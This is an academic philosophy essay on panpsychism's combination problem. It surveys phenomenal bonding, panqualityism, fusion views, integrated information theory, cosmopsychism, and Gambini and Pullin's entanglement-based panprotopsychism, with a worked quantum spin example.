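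This reply avoids the summing of subjects, but it assumes that qualities can exist without awareness, and a critic can use that assumption against it. If redness can exist in a particle without anyone experiencing it, it is hard to see why a blended field of redness, coldness and tiredness could not also exist without anyone experiencing it. Coleman adds that some parts of a brain represent the qualities of other parts by taking on those qualities, and that awareness consists in this. Chalmers objects that this is a functional account of awareness. Anyone who thinks that functions do not guarantee experience will think that they do not guarantee awareness either.

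The reply also changes the view under discussion. If the qualities in particles are not experiences, the position is a form of panprotopsychism. Coleman later classified it that way, and Coleman's *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* opens by presenting the position as better than panpsychism in that it avoids the subject combination problem.

### Whether panpsychist zombies are possible

The second claim is that small subjects really could exist without Ann, but Goff's examples show at most that this is conceivable. Some conceivable things are impossible, such as water that is not H2O, so a further principle is needed to get from conceivability to possibility.

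Goff proposes that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible if the concepts involved are transparent. A concept is transparent if anyone who has it can work out, by reasoning alone, what it is for something to fall under it. The concept of a million-sided object is transparent, but the concept of water is not, because nobody can learn by reasoning that water is H2O. The concept of a Lego brick is not transparent either, since bricks are made of a plastic whose atomic make-up we learn from chemists. When we conceive of a stack of bricks without a tower, we therefore do not fully understand what we are conceiving of, and cannot infer that it is possible. Goff argues that the concept of pain someone forms by attending to a pain is transparent, because it reveals what it is for something to feel that way. If so, we fully understand what we are conceiving of when we conceive of a hundred feeling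 subjects and no others, and such a situation is possible.

Physicalists such as David Papineau deny that concepts of experience are transparent, and hold that they refer to brain states without revealing that they do. Most panpsychists cannot say the same, because they rely on a similar step to argue from the conceivability of ordinary zombies to the falsity of physicalism. Goff challenges them to find a relevant difference between the two cases. If microexperiential zombies can be conceivable but impossible, ordinary zombies can be too, and then there is no need to suppose that electrons have experiences. The challenge gives people who became panpsychists for other reasons no reason to accept the second claim, but there are few such people.

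A panpsychist could instead plead ignorance, since nobody knows what it is like to be an electron. Chalmers imagines Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, learning both the physical facts and what it is like to be a quark or a photon. He thinks it is very uncertain whether she could then work out what seeing red is like. Goff answers that No Summing of Subjects is supposed to hold whatever the subjects feel. He adds that if the relevant facts about electrons are not facts about what they feel, then those other facts provide the explanation and the electrons' feelings are unnecessary.

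A better reason for doubt is that someone may know what a pain feels like without knowing everything about the subject who has it. Goff himself allowed in 2011 that introspection might reveal only part of a subject's nature, so that a subject could be made of parts without seeming to be. If so, someone who conceives of a hundred subjects without a further one may not fully understand the case, even if the concept of each feeling is transparent.

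The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* notes that conceiving of small subjects in spatial or functional relations does not seem to close the gap. But this point concerns physical relations as physicists describe them. Those relations may also have a nature that the equations leave out, and some panpsychists look for a solution there.

### Whether there is a further subject

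Someone could also deny the third claim. Hume reported that he found many perceptions in his mind but no self that had them, and Russell and James were at times tempted to do without subjects. If there are no subjects, there is no need to explain how they combine. Chalmers replies that phenomenal properties are properties of something, and that the problem returns in another form even without subjects. Ann's experiences still belong together in a way that hers and Bo's do not. If no subject unites Ann's experiences, they form a bundle or stream, and it is no easier to see how many separate small streams could combine into a large one.

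The denial would be more convincing if unity were also an illusion, as Dennett thinks much of it is. But the argument requires only that someone hears Bo while seeing him, and that none of Ann's particles does both.

A panpsychist could agree that Ann is a subject but deny that she is a subject in addition to her particles, by supposing that one of those particles has all of her experience. Goff calls the corresponding duplicate his "homunculus twin", and admits that it is the one microexperiential zombie that is not conceivable, because the particle already has the experience. But a single particle has hardly any influence on what a body does, so Ann's pain would have almost no effect on her behaviour. Only a remarkable coincidence or a very strange kind of influence would make one particle's experience match the changing state of her eyes, ears and skin. Chalmers adds that quarks are all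 alike, so if one had Ann's experience, the others presumably would too.

### Whether everyone has a combination problem

Panpsychists have to explain how small experiences could yield new experiences, new subjects and new phenomenal characters. In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici (2019) argues that other philosophers have to explain a counterpart to each of these.

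New experiences arise whenever experiences are unified. If Ann's seeing Bo and her hearing him are parts of one experience, as Bayne and Chalmers hold, then that experience is a further one that includes both. Mental structure raises the same question. Thinking that Lisa loves Sally involves more than thinking of Lisa, of love and of Sally, since the same elements also make up the thought that Sally loves Lisa. New phenomenal characters also arise when someone learning to taste wine notices flavours they could not notice before, and these are somehow related to the flavours they already knew. Mendelovici takes this to be a relative of the panpsychist's problem about qualities, which she thinks is the least clearly shared of the three problems.

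New subjects are the hardest to match. Mendelovici suggests that a subject may just be a set of unified experiences, so that explaining unity is enough to explain subjects. The obvious objection is that there is only one subject throughout when Ann's seeing and hearing are unified, whereas the panpsychist's particles are supposed to remain subjects after they form a larger one. Mendelovici answers that this difference depends on two assumptions, each of which panpsychists can reject. The first is that small experiences still exist separately after they combine. The second is that experiences like Ann's do not exist separately once they are unified, so that nothing in her head has the sight of Bo's face without the sound of his voice.

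Both answers face difficulties. If small experiences stop existing separately, something should happen to the particles that had them, but in classical physics nothing does. If unified experiences also exist separately, Ann's head contains many subjects besides Ann, and nobody could detect them by introspection. Mendelovici is right that no introspective evidence counts against this, but that is a weak reason to believe it.

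A physicalist has less to explain here than a panpsychist. Physicalists think that unconscious brain processes make up experiences, and they can identify Ann with a brain or an organism without supposing that its parts were ever subjects. Mendelovici cites Luke Roelofs's argument that the problem arises for anyone who thinks a conscious thing can have conscious parts on which its consciousness entirely depends. A physicalist who believes that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient is a subject comes close to that view. If surgeons could reconnect the hemispheres, two subjects would presumably become one. But the physicalist could say that a single network had replaced two separate ones, without having to claim that the two earlier subjects survived inside the new one.

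Physicalists and panpsychists share the problem of unity, since information sharing may not be enough to explain a joint experience. Mendelovici infers from such cases that we may all be ignorant of important facts about how mental things combine, and that panpsychists can appeal to this ignorance when critics say that small experiences could not make up large ones.

Appealing to unknown facts about combination is a reasonable defence against the charge that panpsychism is incoherent, but it does less to show that panpsychism is better than physicalism. Physicalists can equally say that we do not know how brain processes make up experience, and Coleman reports that they often answer panpsychists this way. Panpsychists recommended their view by saying that it would make experience intelligible where physicalism had not. If they have to appeal to unknown facts, they have not yet made it intelligible.

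## How panpsychists try to explain a unified subject

Some panpsychists go beyond appealing to unknown facts about combination and propose specific explanations of how Ann can be one subject although her body consists of a vast number of small ones. Each explanation rejects some part of the argument that small subjects in physical relations never guarantee a further subject. One group accepts the principle that Ann's parts and the relations among them fix everything about her, but holds that the argument relies on a wrong description of the parts or the relations. Another group rejects the principle, at least in the strong form that holds whatever the laws of nature are.

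### A relation that bonds subjects

Goff accepts that a hundred subjects, with all their feelings, could exist without a hundred-and-first. He supposes that subjects produce a further subject only when they stand in a certain relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, just as the parts of a car engine make up an engine only when they fit together correctly.

No relation, as physicists describe it, seems able to do this. But Goff thinks physicists may leave out the nature of relations, just as panpsychists say they leave out the nature of mass and charge. For example, physicists describe distance mathematically, but there is presumably more to distance than the mathematics. Bonding could be the hidden nature of some such relation.

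Goff also explains why we have no clear idea of bonding. A surgeon who looks at Ann's brain does not see her as a subject, so perception cannot show how subjects are related to one another. Introspection shows each person only one subject, so it cannot show a relation between subjects either. Goff can therefore describe bonding only by its result: "when subjects stand in it they produce a further subject". He concedes that this leaves us without an understanding of how subjects combine, but argues that panpsychism is such a simple and unified view that we should believe in the relation anyway. That argument depends on the case for panpsychism, and the combination problem is one of the main reasons to doubt that case.

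Describing the bonding relation by its result also risks making part-whole supervenience trivial, as Healey's complete composition relation does. If bonding is just whatever relation holds when there is a further subject, no difference in consciousness could count against the principle.

Goff can avoid this result if the description only identifies the relation, as biologists could identify DNA by its role in inheritance and then describe it in other terms. If bonding were the hidden nature of distance, part-whole supervenience would imply that two systems whose particles have the same feelings and the same spacing must contain the same subjects. That claim is not trivial, because it could be false. But there is no independent evidence that distance, or any other particular relation, bonds subjects. Until someone identifies the relation, we cannot use the principle to determine which systems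 must be alike.

### Whether we already know the relation

In *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism*, Miller tries to give a better description of bonding, proposing that it is co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that someone has together, as when Ann watches a bird and hears it sing. Miller holds that a relation must meet three conditions to count as bonding.

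1. There is something it is like for the relation to hold.
2. The relation holds between subjects.
3. Whenever it holds, there must be a further subject.

We know co-consciousness from our own experience. Miller argues that we can extend the concept to the experiences of different subjects, much as we extend the concept of "earlier than" from the days we live through to the history of the universe. If one small subject's experience of Bo's face were co-conscious with another's experience of his voice, there would be something it is like to have both, and so someone would have both.

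Siddharth (2021), in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, objects that Goff and Miller assume what they need to show. Human subjects seem indivisible, and their experiences seem private, meaning that one subject's experience cannot also belong to another. If subjects are like this, no relation could combine them. Siddharth compares bonding to an invented relation between cubes. Two cubes of volume 1 that touch at one face have a total volume of 2. Someone could define "volume contraction" as the relation that gives them a total of 1.5 and add that we do not understand how it works, but this would not make it possible. Extending a familiar concept does not help either. Overlapping cubes do have a total volume below 2, but it does not follow that cubes that merely touch could. Siddharth adds that the co-consciousness we know relates experiences, not subjects.

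Miller (2022), in *A Reply to S Siddharth's 'Against Phenomenal Bonding'*, answers that the argument about small subjects was meant to reveal a gap in explanation and does not show that composite subjects are incoherent. Miller argues that Siddharth does not justify the claim that subjects are indivisible or private, and that if subjects had no parts, people could not be animals or brains. Miller also holds that co-consciousness can relate subjects indirectly, by relating their experiences, just as two tins of paint can be similar because their colours are similar. If bonding is real, Miller adds, introspection already reveals it, because when Ann notices that her experiences go together, she is noticing how the experiences of her conscious parts go together.

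The point about introspection cannot persuade anyone who doubts bonding, since it depends on the assumption that Ann has conscious parts. The comparison with cubes is not decisive either. Geometry guarantees that the volumes of the touching cubes add up to 2, but the idea of a composite subject is contradictory only on the assumption that subjects are indivisible and private.

Siddharth (2024), in *Are Composite Subjects Possible*, distinguishes the question of what a composite subject would be from the question of how small subjects must be related to form one. An answer to the second question is useful only if composite subjects are possible. Siddharth argues that we know only human subjects directly, so how they seem to us should take priority until someone gives a clear conception of a different kind of subject. But Siddharth concedes that these intuitions have no rigorous defence, and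 that relying on them invites the same charge of assuming the conclusion. Ann also probably could not tell from her experience whether it is private in the relevant sense. She can tell how her pain feels, but she could hardly tell by introspection whether some part of her brain feels it too.

Ortiz Medina (2026), who thinks bonding is the most promising answer to the combination problem, argues in *Vinculación fenoménica y co-conciencia como solución al problema de la combinación* that co-consciousness meets none of Miller's three conditions. When Ann sees and hears the bird, she notices the sight and the sound together but nothing further that joins them, so the relation seems to have no feel of its own. Miller's case that co-consciousness can hold between subjects draws on split-brain patients, but it is unsettled whether their hemispheres are separate subjects. Ortiz Medina argues that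 without a feel of its own, co-consciousness cannot guarantee a further subject, and we can still conceive of small subjects that are co-conscious although nobody has their joint experience.

The objection about the missing ingredient is persuasive, but it is harder to accept that we can conceive of co-conscious subjects without a further subject. If two experiences are co-conscious, there is something it is like to have them together, so it seems contradictory to say that nobody has them together. Miller's difficulty is to show that co-consciousness could hold between the experiences of different subjects.

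Ortiz Medina also objects that co-consciousness is symmetric and therefore cannot explain why small subjects make up a large one and not the reverse. This objection is weaker, because being next to something is symmetric too, yet bricks next to one another make up a wall. Ortiz Medina suggests looking for a relation that does not connect subjects only through their feelings. Goff has proposed, for example, that experience is one aspect of a larger property, "consciousness+", whose other aspects introspection does not reveal. Those aspects might explain how subjects combine, but the explanation would then depend on something other than experience.

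### Sharing experiences

Luke Roelofs questions the idea of privacy in *Combining Minds* (2015), arguing that a whole subject's experience could follow intelligibly from the experiences of its parts and their relations, as a body's physical properties follow from those of its parts. Roelofs defends this only as a possibility and does not claim that people actually consist of conscious particles.

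The familiar examples of privacy involve separate people, as when Ann cannot feel Bo's toothache. Roelofs proposes that privacy holds between separate subjects but not between a subject and its own parts. If Ann's foot is touching the floor, Ann is touching the floor, and there is only one contact. In the same way, if some part of Ann has an experience, Ann has that same experience. On this view, a larger subject whose parts have James's hundred feelings has all hundred itself, so it does not need a hundred-and-first feeling in order to feel anything.

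This principle of inheritance does not explain unity. It also implies that the pair of Ann and Cy sees Bo's face, because Ann does, and hears his voice, because Cy does. Yet nobody has both experiences together. Anyone who applies the principle to every collection must therefore give up Bayne and Chalmers's thesis that all of a subject's experiences at a time are unified, or find a reason not to count the pair as a subject.

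Roelofs adds a second principle in later work, that phenomenal unity is the inner nature of at least one fundamental physical relation. When particles stand in that relation, their experiences join into one. Roelofs suggests that each experience in a unified field may carry an indication of the others, much as someone who sees the front of a house usually has a sense of the back as well. Roelofs says more than Goff about what unity is like for the subject, but this proposal requires even the simplest experiences in a human brain to indicate other experiences.

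Siddharth replies that Roelofs has shown that subjects could share experiences if they could overlap, but not that they could overlap. Siddharth also objects to the view, which Roelofs takes from Lewis, that a whole just is its parts. On this view, someone who has counted all the cats in the world adds nothing by also counting the whole they make up. If so, Siddharth argues, there is no composite subject to inherit anything. A defender can answer that the whole is as real as the cats. But if Ann just is her particles, her joint experience, which none of them has, must come from the relations among them. The defence therefore depends on the claim that a physical relation has unity as its inner nature, and the evidence for that claim is no better than the evidence for bonding.

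### Parts without points of view

Coleman keeps part-whole supervenience by holding that particles have qualities but are not subjects. Murphy (2021) quotes a formula for this view, "phenomenal qualities are irreducible but subjects are reducible".

Coleman gives up small subjects because a point of view seems to consist partly in what it leaves out. Imagine a subject that sees only red and another that sees only blue. If both survived inside a larger subject, it would have to experience only red and also only blue, which no single experience could do. Miller replies that there is no explanation of why one awareness should exclude another in this way. One could add that seeing only red is a limitation of the small subject, and the larger subject could inherit the red without the limitation.

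Coleman's own proposal has an advantage over functionalism. A functionalist has to explain the hurtfulness of pain by what pain does. Coleman puts the qualities in the particles and uses function only to explain how someone becomes aware of them. But the combination problem is about that awareness, so Chalmers's objection to functional accounts of awareness still applies. Turner, in *The Combination Problem*, calls Coleman's view panqualityism and discusses a reply by Kevin Morris, who argues that panpsychism itself may still solve the problem.

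### New subjects and fused subjects

Emergent panpsychists hold that Ann arises from her particles by a basic law of nature. In *There is No Combination Problem*, Goff describes the subject of Ann's experience as a brain, or something similar, made entirely of physical parts, although truths about what it feels do not hold in virtue of facts about those parts. On this view, part-whole supervenience holds for experience given our laws of nature, but it is not metaphysically necessary.

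Bonding can also take an emergent form. Goff distinguishes making something exist from constituting it. If God wills that there be light, there must be light, but the light is a new thing and does not consist in God's willing. Goff thinks bonded subjects could guarantee a further subject in this way, but argues that they could not constitute one. Ann's experience would then supervene on her bonded particles whatever the laws were, but she would be something over and above them. Supervenience was too weak to define physicalism because it allows this same combination.

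Both kinds of emergence share the dualist's difficulty with mental causation, because they add Ann's pain to particles that already cause all the physical effects. If bonded subjects or shared experiences make up her pain, the difficulty does not arise, because the pain's effects are their effects. Coleman's qualities also have effects, since they belong to the particles that cause the physical effects.

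Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* reports a reply by Hedda Hassel Mørch. Neuroscientists find no gaps in the physical causes of what a brain does, but this shows only that physical events have physical causes, not that all those causes are microscopic. If Ann's pain is a physical state of her whole brain, it could be one of those causes without leaving a gap. However, if the state of the whole does something the particles alone would not do, particles in a conscious brain should sometimes behave differently from what the laws for particles predict. Goff says that we do not seem to find this.

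Mørch and William Seager avoid the competition between Ann and her particles by supposing that the small subjects do not survive alongside her. Mørch calls this the fusion view in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism*. On this view, small experiences blend under certain conditions into one large experience, which replaces them. Only the large experience can then cause anything, so it is not redundant. Seager gives entangled particles and black holes as physical examples of parts that lose their individuality, but nothing similar seems to happen in the brain. Mørch thinks the parts need not disappear, as long as they come to depend on the whole.

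Goff raises a dilemma for the fusion view. If fusion leaves the properties of the particles as they were, Ann would have a heap of tiny experiences all at once, with nothing like the structure of a visual scene. If fusion changes those properties, fused brains should obey different physical laws from other matter. Mørch allows that a fused brain might look no different to a physicist, though she admits this would be somewhat odd. In that case the fusion view would escape refutation, but physicists could not tell from a brain's behaviour whether fusion had occurred.

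### The exclusion postulate

All these views need to say which groups of particles form subjects. The common-sense answer is organisms or their brains, but there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism. Vagueness of this kind is harmless for a word like "tall", because we have never settled exactly which heights it covers. Goff doubts that "conscious" is vague in this way, and thinks there must always be a definite fact about whether a basic subject exists. That leaves two simple answers, that particles never form a further subject or that they always do. Since at least one such subject exists, Goff chose the second in *There is No Combination Problem*, which implies that Ann's teeth, Bo's toenails and the planet Venus together form a subject.

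Most panpsychists want a more restrictive answer, and integrated information theory offers one. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed it as a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. It assigns each system a quantity, Φ ("phi"), that measures how much the system's present state constrains its immediate past and future, and how much that constraint depends on connections among the system's parts. According to the theory's exclusion postulate, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than any of its parts and more than any larger system that contains it.

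Suppose that none of three units, A, B and C, has any Φ on its own. A and B are closely connected, while C is connected only weakly to B. The table gives invented values for three systems, before and after C's connection to B becomes stronger.

| System | Φ before | Conscious before? | Φ after | Conscious after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |
| B and C | 1 | No | 3 | No |
| A, B and C | 2 | No | 5 | Yes |

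At first the pair A and B has the maximum Φ, so the trio that contains it is not conscious. When the trio's Φ rises to 5, the trio becomes conscious and the pair stops being conscious, even though the pair's own Φ has not changed. Whether a system is conscious therefore depends partly on what it is attached to, as Sider claimed about the part of a person that includes everything except one finger.

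The postulate would explain why a cup of coffee is not conscious, if its molecules have more Φ than the whole cup. It might also explain why people lose consciousness under anaesthetic, if Φ in the relevant area of the brain falls below its value in some smaller group of neurons. But researchers cannot yet calculate Φ precisely for a brain, so this remains a conjecture.

Mørch distinguishes two claims the theory makes about combination. The first is that unified consciousness occurs wherever Φ is at a maximum. The second is that this correlation follows from truths about experience that are self-evident on introspection. If the second claim were correct, the theory would solve the combination problem by itself. Mørch calls the case for it contentious, and Goff considers the argument for exclusion weak. It is not self-evident that a conscious being cannot have a conscious part, and Roelofs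 gives a coherent account of how it might.

Without the explanatory claim, the postulate only states when combination occurs. The number 5 in the table does not show why three units should together have one experience. We can still conceive of the same three units, connected in the same way, each having its own feeling, with no joint experience.

A rule about when combination occurs is still useful to panpsychists who have another account of how it occurs. With such a rule, fusion theorists would know which physical change to look for. The rule would also provide the independent description of bonding that Goff lacks, since bonding could be the hidden nature of the causal relations inside a system with maximal Φ. Mørch points out that, oddly, whether a causal relation between A and B had that hidden nature would then depend on how much Φ other, overlapping systems had.

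The theory also conflicts with the usual form of panpsychism in one respect. Φ often peaks at a coarse scale, perhaps that of neurons. If so, the theory implies that a brain with silicon neurons that worked just like ours would have the same experience as ours, and that its atoms would have no experience of their own, because of exclusion. But panpsychists say that experience is the inner nature of everything physics describes, so the different behavior of carbon and silicon should reflect a difference in experience, and on this theory there would be none.

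Mørch considers two modifications. The first applies exclusion only among systems at the same scale, so atoms keep their experiences while they are part of a brain. Ann's experience of a uniform patch of green might then consist of experiences that are not green, although it seems to her to have no parts. The second holds that details too small to affect the structure of Ann's experience might still affect its quality, in which case a silicon brain would experience colours we cannot imagine. Neither modification explains how microscopic differences become differences in what Ann experiences.

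### Starting from the universe

Cosmopsychists instead explain the parts in terms of the whole. They build on Jonathan Schaffer's view that the universe as a whole is the one fundamental thing and that everything else depends on it. In physical terms, fields fill all of space, and particles are local disturbances in them. Cosmopsychists add that the universe is conscious and that its experience is what the fields are in themselves. Goff stresses that this experience need not involve thought or purpose.

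Cosmopsychists have to explain how one subject yields billions of others, rather than how particles combine into Ann. Miri Albahari named this the de-combination problem. It seems conceivable that the universe could have its single vast experience without any of its parts being conscious. Albahari also argues that if the universe had everyone's experiences, it would have everyone's thoughts, and so would contradict itself whenever Ann and Bo disagreed.

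The view denies that the parts make the whole what it is. This is compatible with the universe supervening on its parts and their relations, because supervenience does not settle which depends on the other. The view also faces the same choice about Ann as before. If she is nothing over and above the universe's experience, it is unclear why she is a subject in her own right. If a law adds her experience as something new, it seems to have no effects.

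Goff's hybrid cosmopsychism is an attempt to avoid both problems. Its laws create new subjects but no new experiences.

1. The universe has an extremely complex experience, part of which is located in the region of Ann's brain.
2. When her brain meets a certain physical condition, a basic law brings a new subject into existence there.
3. Another law transfers to the new subject only those aspects of the local experience that match the structure of human experience.
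4. When the condition no longer holds, for example at Ann's death, these aspects return to the universe.

Goff illustrates the transfer with a witch who passes a headache to a passer-by, who gets the very same headache and not just a similar one. Transfer can also be partial. Someone who experiences a lake with trees and birds might lose the experience of the trees and birds to someone else and keep that of the lake. In the same way, the universe keeps whatever aspects Ann does not take, so it never has her thoughts. Goff leaves it to scientists to discover the physical condition, and uses the exclusion postulate as an example. He has to exempt the universe from the postulate, because otherwise Ann and the universe could not both be conscious.

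The main argument for starting from the universe concerns structure. Suppose Ann feels pain, hunger and an itch at the same time, and the brain states responsible happen to form a circle. She does not experience a circle as a result. Goff infers that particles could pass their feelings to Ann without giving her any experience of how those feelings were arranged. On this view, the universe's experience already includes relations as well as qualities, so the laws only have to extract a simpler structure from a richer one.

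The hybrid view handles mental causation better than ordinary emergent panpsychism. Ann's pain is an aspect of the fields that were already moving matter, so its effects do not compete with physical causes. One objection is that only the experiences have effects, and the subjects merely receive them. Goff answers that experiences may be unable to exist without a subject, or that a subject may be nothing but a bundle of experiences had together. Either answer gives the pain its effects. But Goff also holds that matter behaves in the same way whether or not new subjects emerge. Ann's being the one who feels the pain therefore makes no difference to her behaviour. If the pain had remained the universe's experience and not become hers, her hand would still have moved, and her mouth would still have said that it hurt.

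Goff argues that the laws also close the explanatory gap, because nobody can conceive of them holding in the right conditions without subjects like Ann existing. A dualist can say the same about psychophysical laws. The hybrid view's advantages over dualism are a better account of mental causation and a single kind of basic property. Ann's experience is unified because it comes from the universe's experience, whose unity Goff takes as basic.

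## Entangled quantum systems and the limits of part-whole supervenience

Emergent panpsychists give up the principle that parts and their relations fix the whole to make room for a unified subject. The physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin reject it on physical grounds. They argue that it holds for classical systems but fails for entangled ones, and that the combination problem arises from applying it where it fails.

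### Two pairs that differ only as pairs

Electrons and some other particles have spin, a kind of angular momentum. Physicists measure it by sending a particle through a magnet, which deflects it along the magnet's axis. An electron gives only two results, "up" (+½ħ) and "down" (−½ħ), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, whereas a classical spinning ball could give any value in between.

Suppose a source sends one particle to Ann and another to Bo, who works in a distant laboratory. Write ↑↓ for the case where Ann's particle is up and Bo's is down along a vertical axis, z, and ↓↑ for the reverse. A quantum state gives each case a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude gives the probability. Here are two possible states of the pair. (The second is one of three that physicists call triplet states.)

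singlet = (1/√2) ↑↓ − (1/√2) ↓↑

triplet = (1/√2) ↑↓ + (1/√2) ↓↑

In both states each case has a probability of ½, since the minus sign disappears when we square the amplitudes. If Ann and Bo both measure along z, their results are always opposite, whichever state the source produces.

Ann's particle taken by itself is also the same in both. Physicists describe it with a density operator, which here is an equal mixture of up and down. If Ann tilts her magnet by an angle θ, a particle that is definitely up along z gives "up" with probability cos²(θ/2), and one that is definitely down gives it with probability sin²(θ/2). For the equal mixture, the probability is:

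½ cos²(θ/2) + ½ sin²(θ/2) = ½

She therefore gets "up" half the time along every axis, and so does Bo. Neither can tell from one particle which kind of pair it came from.

The difference appears when both turn their magnets to a horizontal axis, x. Write → and ← for up and down along x. The rules of quantum mechanics say that ↑ = (→ + ←)/√2 and ↓ = (→ − ←)/√2. Multiplying out gives:

↑↓ = ½ (→→ − →← + ←→ − ←←)

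↓↑ = ½ (→→ + →← − ←→ − ←←)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the mixed cases, and adding them leaves only the matching ones:

singlet = (1/√2) ←→ − (1/√2) →←

triplet = (1/√2) →→ − (1/√2) ←←

Along x, then, the singlet pair always gives opposite results and the triplet pair always gives the same result.

The pairs also differ in their total spin. The singlet's results are opposite along every axis, so its total spin is 0. The triplet's results cancel along z but add up to +ħ or −ħ along x, and likewise along y, so the magnitude of its total spin is √(ħ² + ħ² + 0) = √2 ħ.

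The last column of the table adds a batch of ordinary, unentangled pairs, half of them prepared as ↑↓ and half as ↓↑.

| | Singlet | Triplet | Unentangled batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particle alone, any axis | up half the time | up half the time | up half the time |
| Both measured along z | always opposite | always opposite | always opposite |
| Both measured along x | always opposite | always the same | the same half the time |
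| Total spin | 0 | √2ħ | no definite value |

Entanglement is therefore more than ignorance about which particle is up, because if each particle were already up or down along z, measurements along x would give random and independent results.

John Bell showed in 1964 that more elaborate instructions, with an answer ready for every axis, cannot explain the results either. Suppose Ann and Bo receive singlet pairs and each chooses at random among three axes 120 degrees apart. Their results are always opposite when they choose the same axis, so Bo's particle must carry the reverse of the answers that Ann's carries. With three axes and only two possible answers, Ann's particle must have the same answer for at least two axes. There are three possible pairs of different axes, and for at least one of them Ann and Bo will get opposite results. If the particles carried instructions, then, results on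 different axes would be opposite at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, and experiments on predictions of this kind have agreed with it. A theory can still add hidden facts about the particles, as David Bohm's does, but then Ann's result may depend on what Bo chooses to measure far away.

### Two kinds of holism

To draw a conclusion about properties from these results, we need a rule for when a quantum system has a property. Gambini and Pullin use the common rule that a system has a property when its state makes the corresponding measurement result certain. By this rule, the singlet pair has a total spin of 0, but neither particle has a definite spin along any axis.

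Suppose the two particles in a singlet pair are a metre apart, and so are the two in a triplet pair. The individual particles match, and so do the distances between them, but the pairs have different total spins. This would be an instance of what Healey calls Physical Property Holism, the claim that some physical objects have intrinsic qualitative properties or relations that do not supervene on those of their basic physical parts. With the stretched spring, by contrast, the extra energy came with a difference in distance.

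Paul Teller drew a related conclusion in the 1980s. He rejected what he called particularism, the view that the world consists of individuals with nonrelational properties and that all relations among them supervene on those properties. His alternative, relational holism, is the view that some relations do not supervene on those properties. In the example, the relation between Ann's and Bo's particles in a spin-zero pair does not follow from what each particle is like.

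Healey's holism implies Teller's, but not the reverse. Whenever a whole has a property that its parts do not determine, we can define a relation that holds among the parts just when the whole has that property, and this relation will not supervene on the parts' intrinsic properties. The reverse implication fails because Healey's supervenience base includes distances. If distances do not supervene on bodies' intrinsic properties, Teller's relational holism is true even in classical physics.

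Morganti (2009), in *A New Look at Relational Holism in Quantum Mechanics*, questions whether entanglement involves irreducible relations. The total spin might instead be a nonrelational property of the pair, with a built-in disposition to give correlated results. Measuring one particle would then act on a single thing spread over two places. On this reading, quantum holism is true but Teller's relational version of it is unnecessary.

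The number of values needed to describe a joint state also grows quickly with the number of particles. A classical system of N particles needs 6N numbers for its positions and velocities, so ten particles need 60. The joint spin state of n particles with two possible results each needs an amplitude for every combination of results. That is 2ⁿ amplitudes, or 1,024 for ten particles. For twenty particles the figures are 120 and 1,048,576. Gambini and Pullin make this comparison, which is between positions and velocities in one case and spins in the other. Comparing spins with spins gives a similar result, since ten unentangled particles need only two amplitudes each, or 20 in all. The joint state needs the other amplitudes to describe how the particles' results are correlated.

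### Quantum panprotopsychism

In papers from 2024 and 2025, Gambini and Pullin use this physics to support a form of panprotopsychism. They start from what they call regularism, the view that the laws of physics have no exceptions but describe only regularities, and so leave open what the things that obey them are like in themselves.

1. Quantum mechanics deals with systems in certain states, and with events. A state is a system's disposition to produce events in other systems. An example of an event is the dot that appears when an electron hits a photographic plate.
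2. States and events have an inner side that physics does not describe. The inner side of an event is something like a quality, and that of a state is something like an inclination or an emotion. Neither need amount to consciousness.
3. A proto-subject is the inner side of a system in a particular state. It begins with the event that puts the system into that state, which resembles a perception, and ends with the event that the system produces in something else, which resembles an act of will.
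4. When two systems interact and become entangled, their proto-subjects merge into one. If the systems do not interact, there are still two.
5. A conscious subject such as Ann is the inner side of a large entangled system coupled to the neurons of a brain.

Gambini and Pullin compare the neurons to a measuring device. In their account, Ann has a new perception when activity in her visual system changes the state of the entangled system, and she acts when the entangled system causes certain neurons to fire. They do not think neurons themselves form a quantum network, and they think attributing experiences to patterns of neural signals is as unfounded as attributing a collective will to a flock of birds.

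The earlier *Beyond the Stalemate* (2014) suggests that entanglement could unify a mind, because entangled variables are no longer independent and so could support "an experience which is a new whole." It also suggests that attention shifts when different sets of variables become entangled, and notes that the brain would need a way to entangle the right ones.

This account resembles the fusion view of Mørch and Seager, on which small subjects do not survive inside the large one. Gambini and Pullin use it to answer Coleman, who argued that a subject that sees only red and one that sees only blue could not both exist inside a larger subject. If the two have merged, there are no longer two points of view to reconcile. James's problem of the hundred feelings also no longer arises, because merging leaves one subject rather than a hundred and one.

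They offer a similar answer to the quality combination problem. A few basic physical properties seemed too few to yield every colour, taste and sound, but the number of amplitudes grows exponentially with the system's size, so a large entangled system has a huge range of possible states. However, even a classical particle has infinitely many possible states, since its position can vary continuously, and having more states does not explain why one should be like tasting coffee and another like hearing a trumpet.

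The claim that the parts lose their individuality also goes further than the example supports. Silberstein, in *Quantum Mechanics*, mentions that particles in a singlet state may lack definite spins but have definite positions. Entangled electrons also keep their mass and charge. If a particle's inner side includes whatever underlies its mass and charge, entangling its spin would not obviously remove the proto-subject it was before.

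### Whether entanglement refutes part-whole supervenience

Elizabeth Miller (2018; not the Miller who defends phenomenal bonding) argues in *Two notions of holism* that entanglement alone does not show that part-whole supervenience is false. According to what she calls the simple argument, if quantum mechanics is roughly true, reality is holistic, and if reality is holistic, some wholes have intrinsic properties that their parts and spatial arrangement do not fix. Miller argues that "holistic" changes meaning between the two steps. In quantum mechanics, the best predictions about an entangled pair are not simply combinations of the best predictions about each particle, but it does not follow that the pair has an intrinsic property that does not supervene on its parts.

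Miller's example is a road sign that flashes a fixed series of messages. Suppose two of its pixels and their neighbours are dark. Someone who knows only this gives each pixel an even chance of lighting up next. Multiplying those chances suggests that both will stay dark a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time, because they always light up or stay dark together. The best prediction is therefore about the pair, although the sign is nothing more than its pixels. Knowing the state of the whole sign would remove the uncertainty. She adds a version in which a loose wire makes the sequence random, so even complete knowledge of the sign does not remove it.

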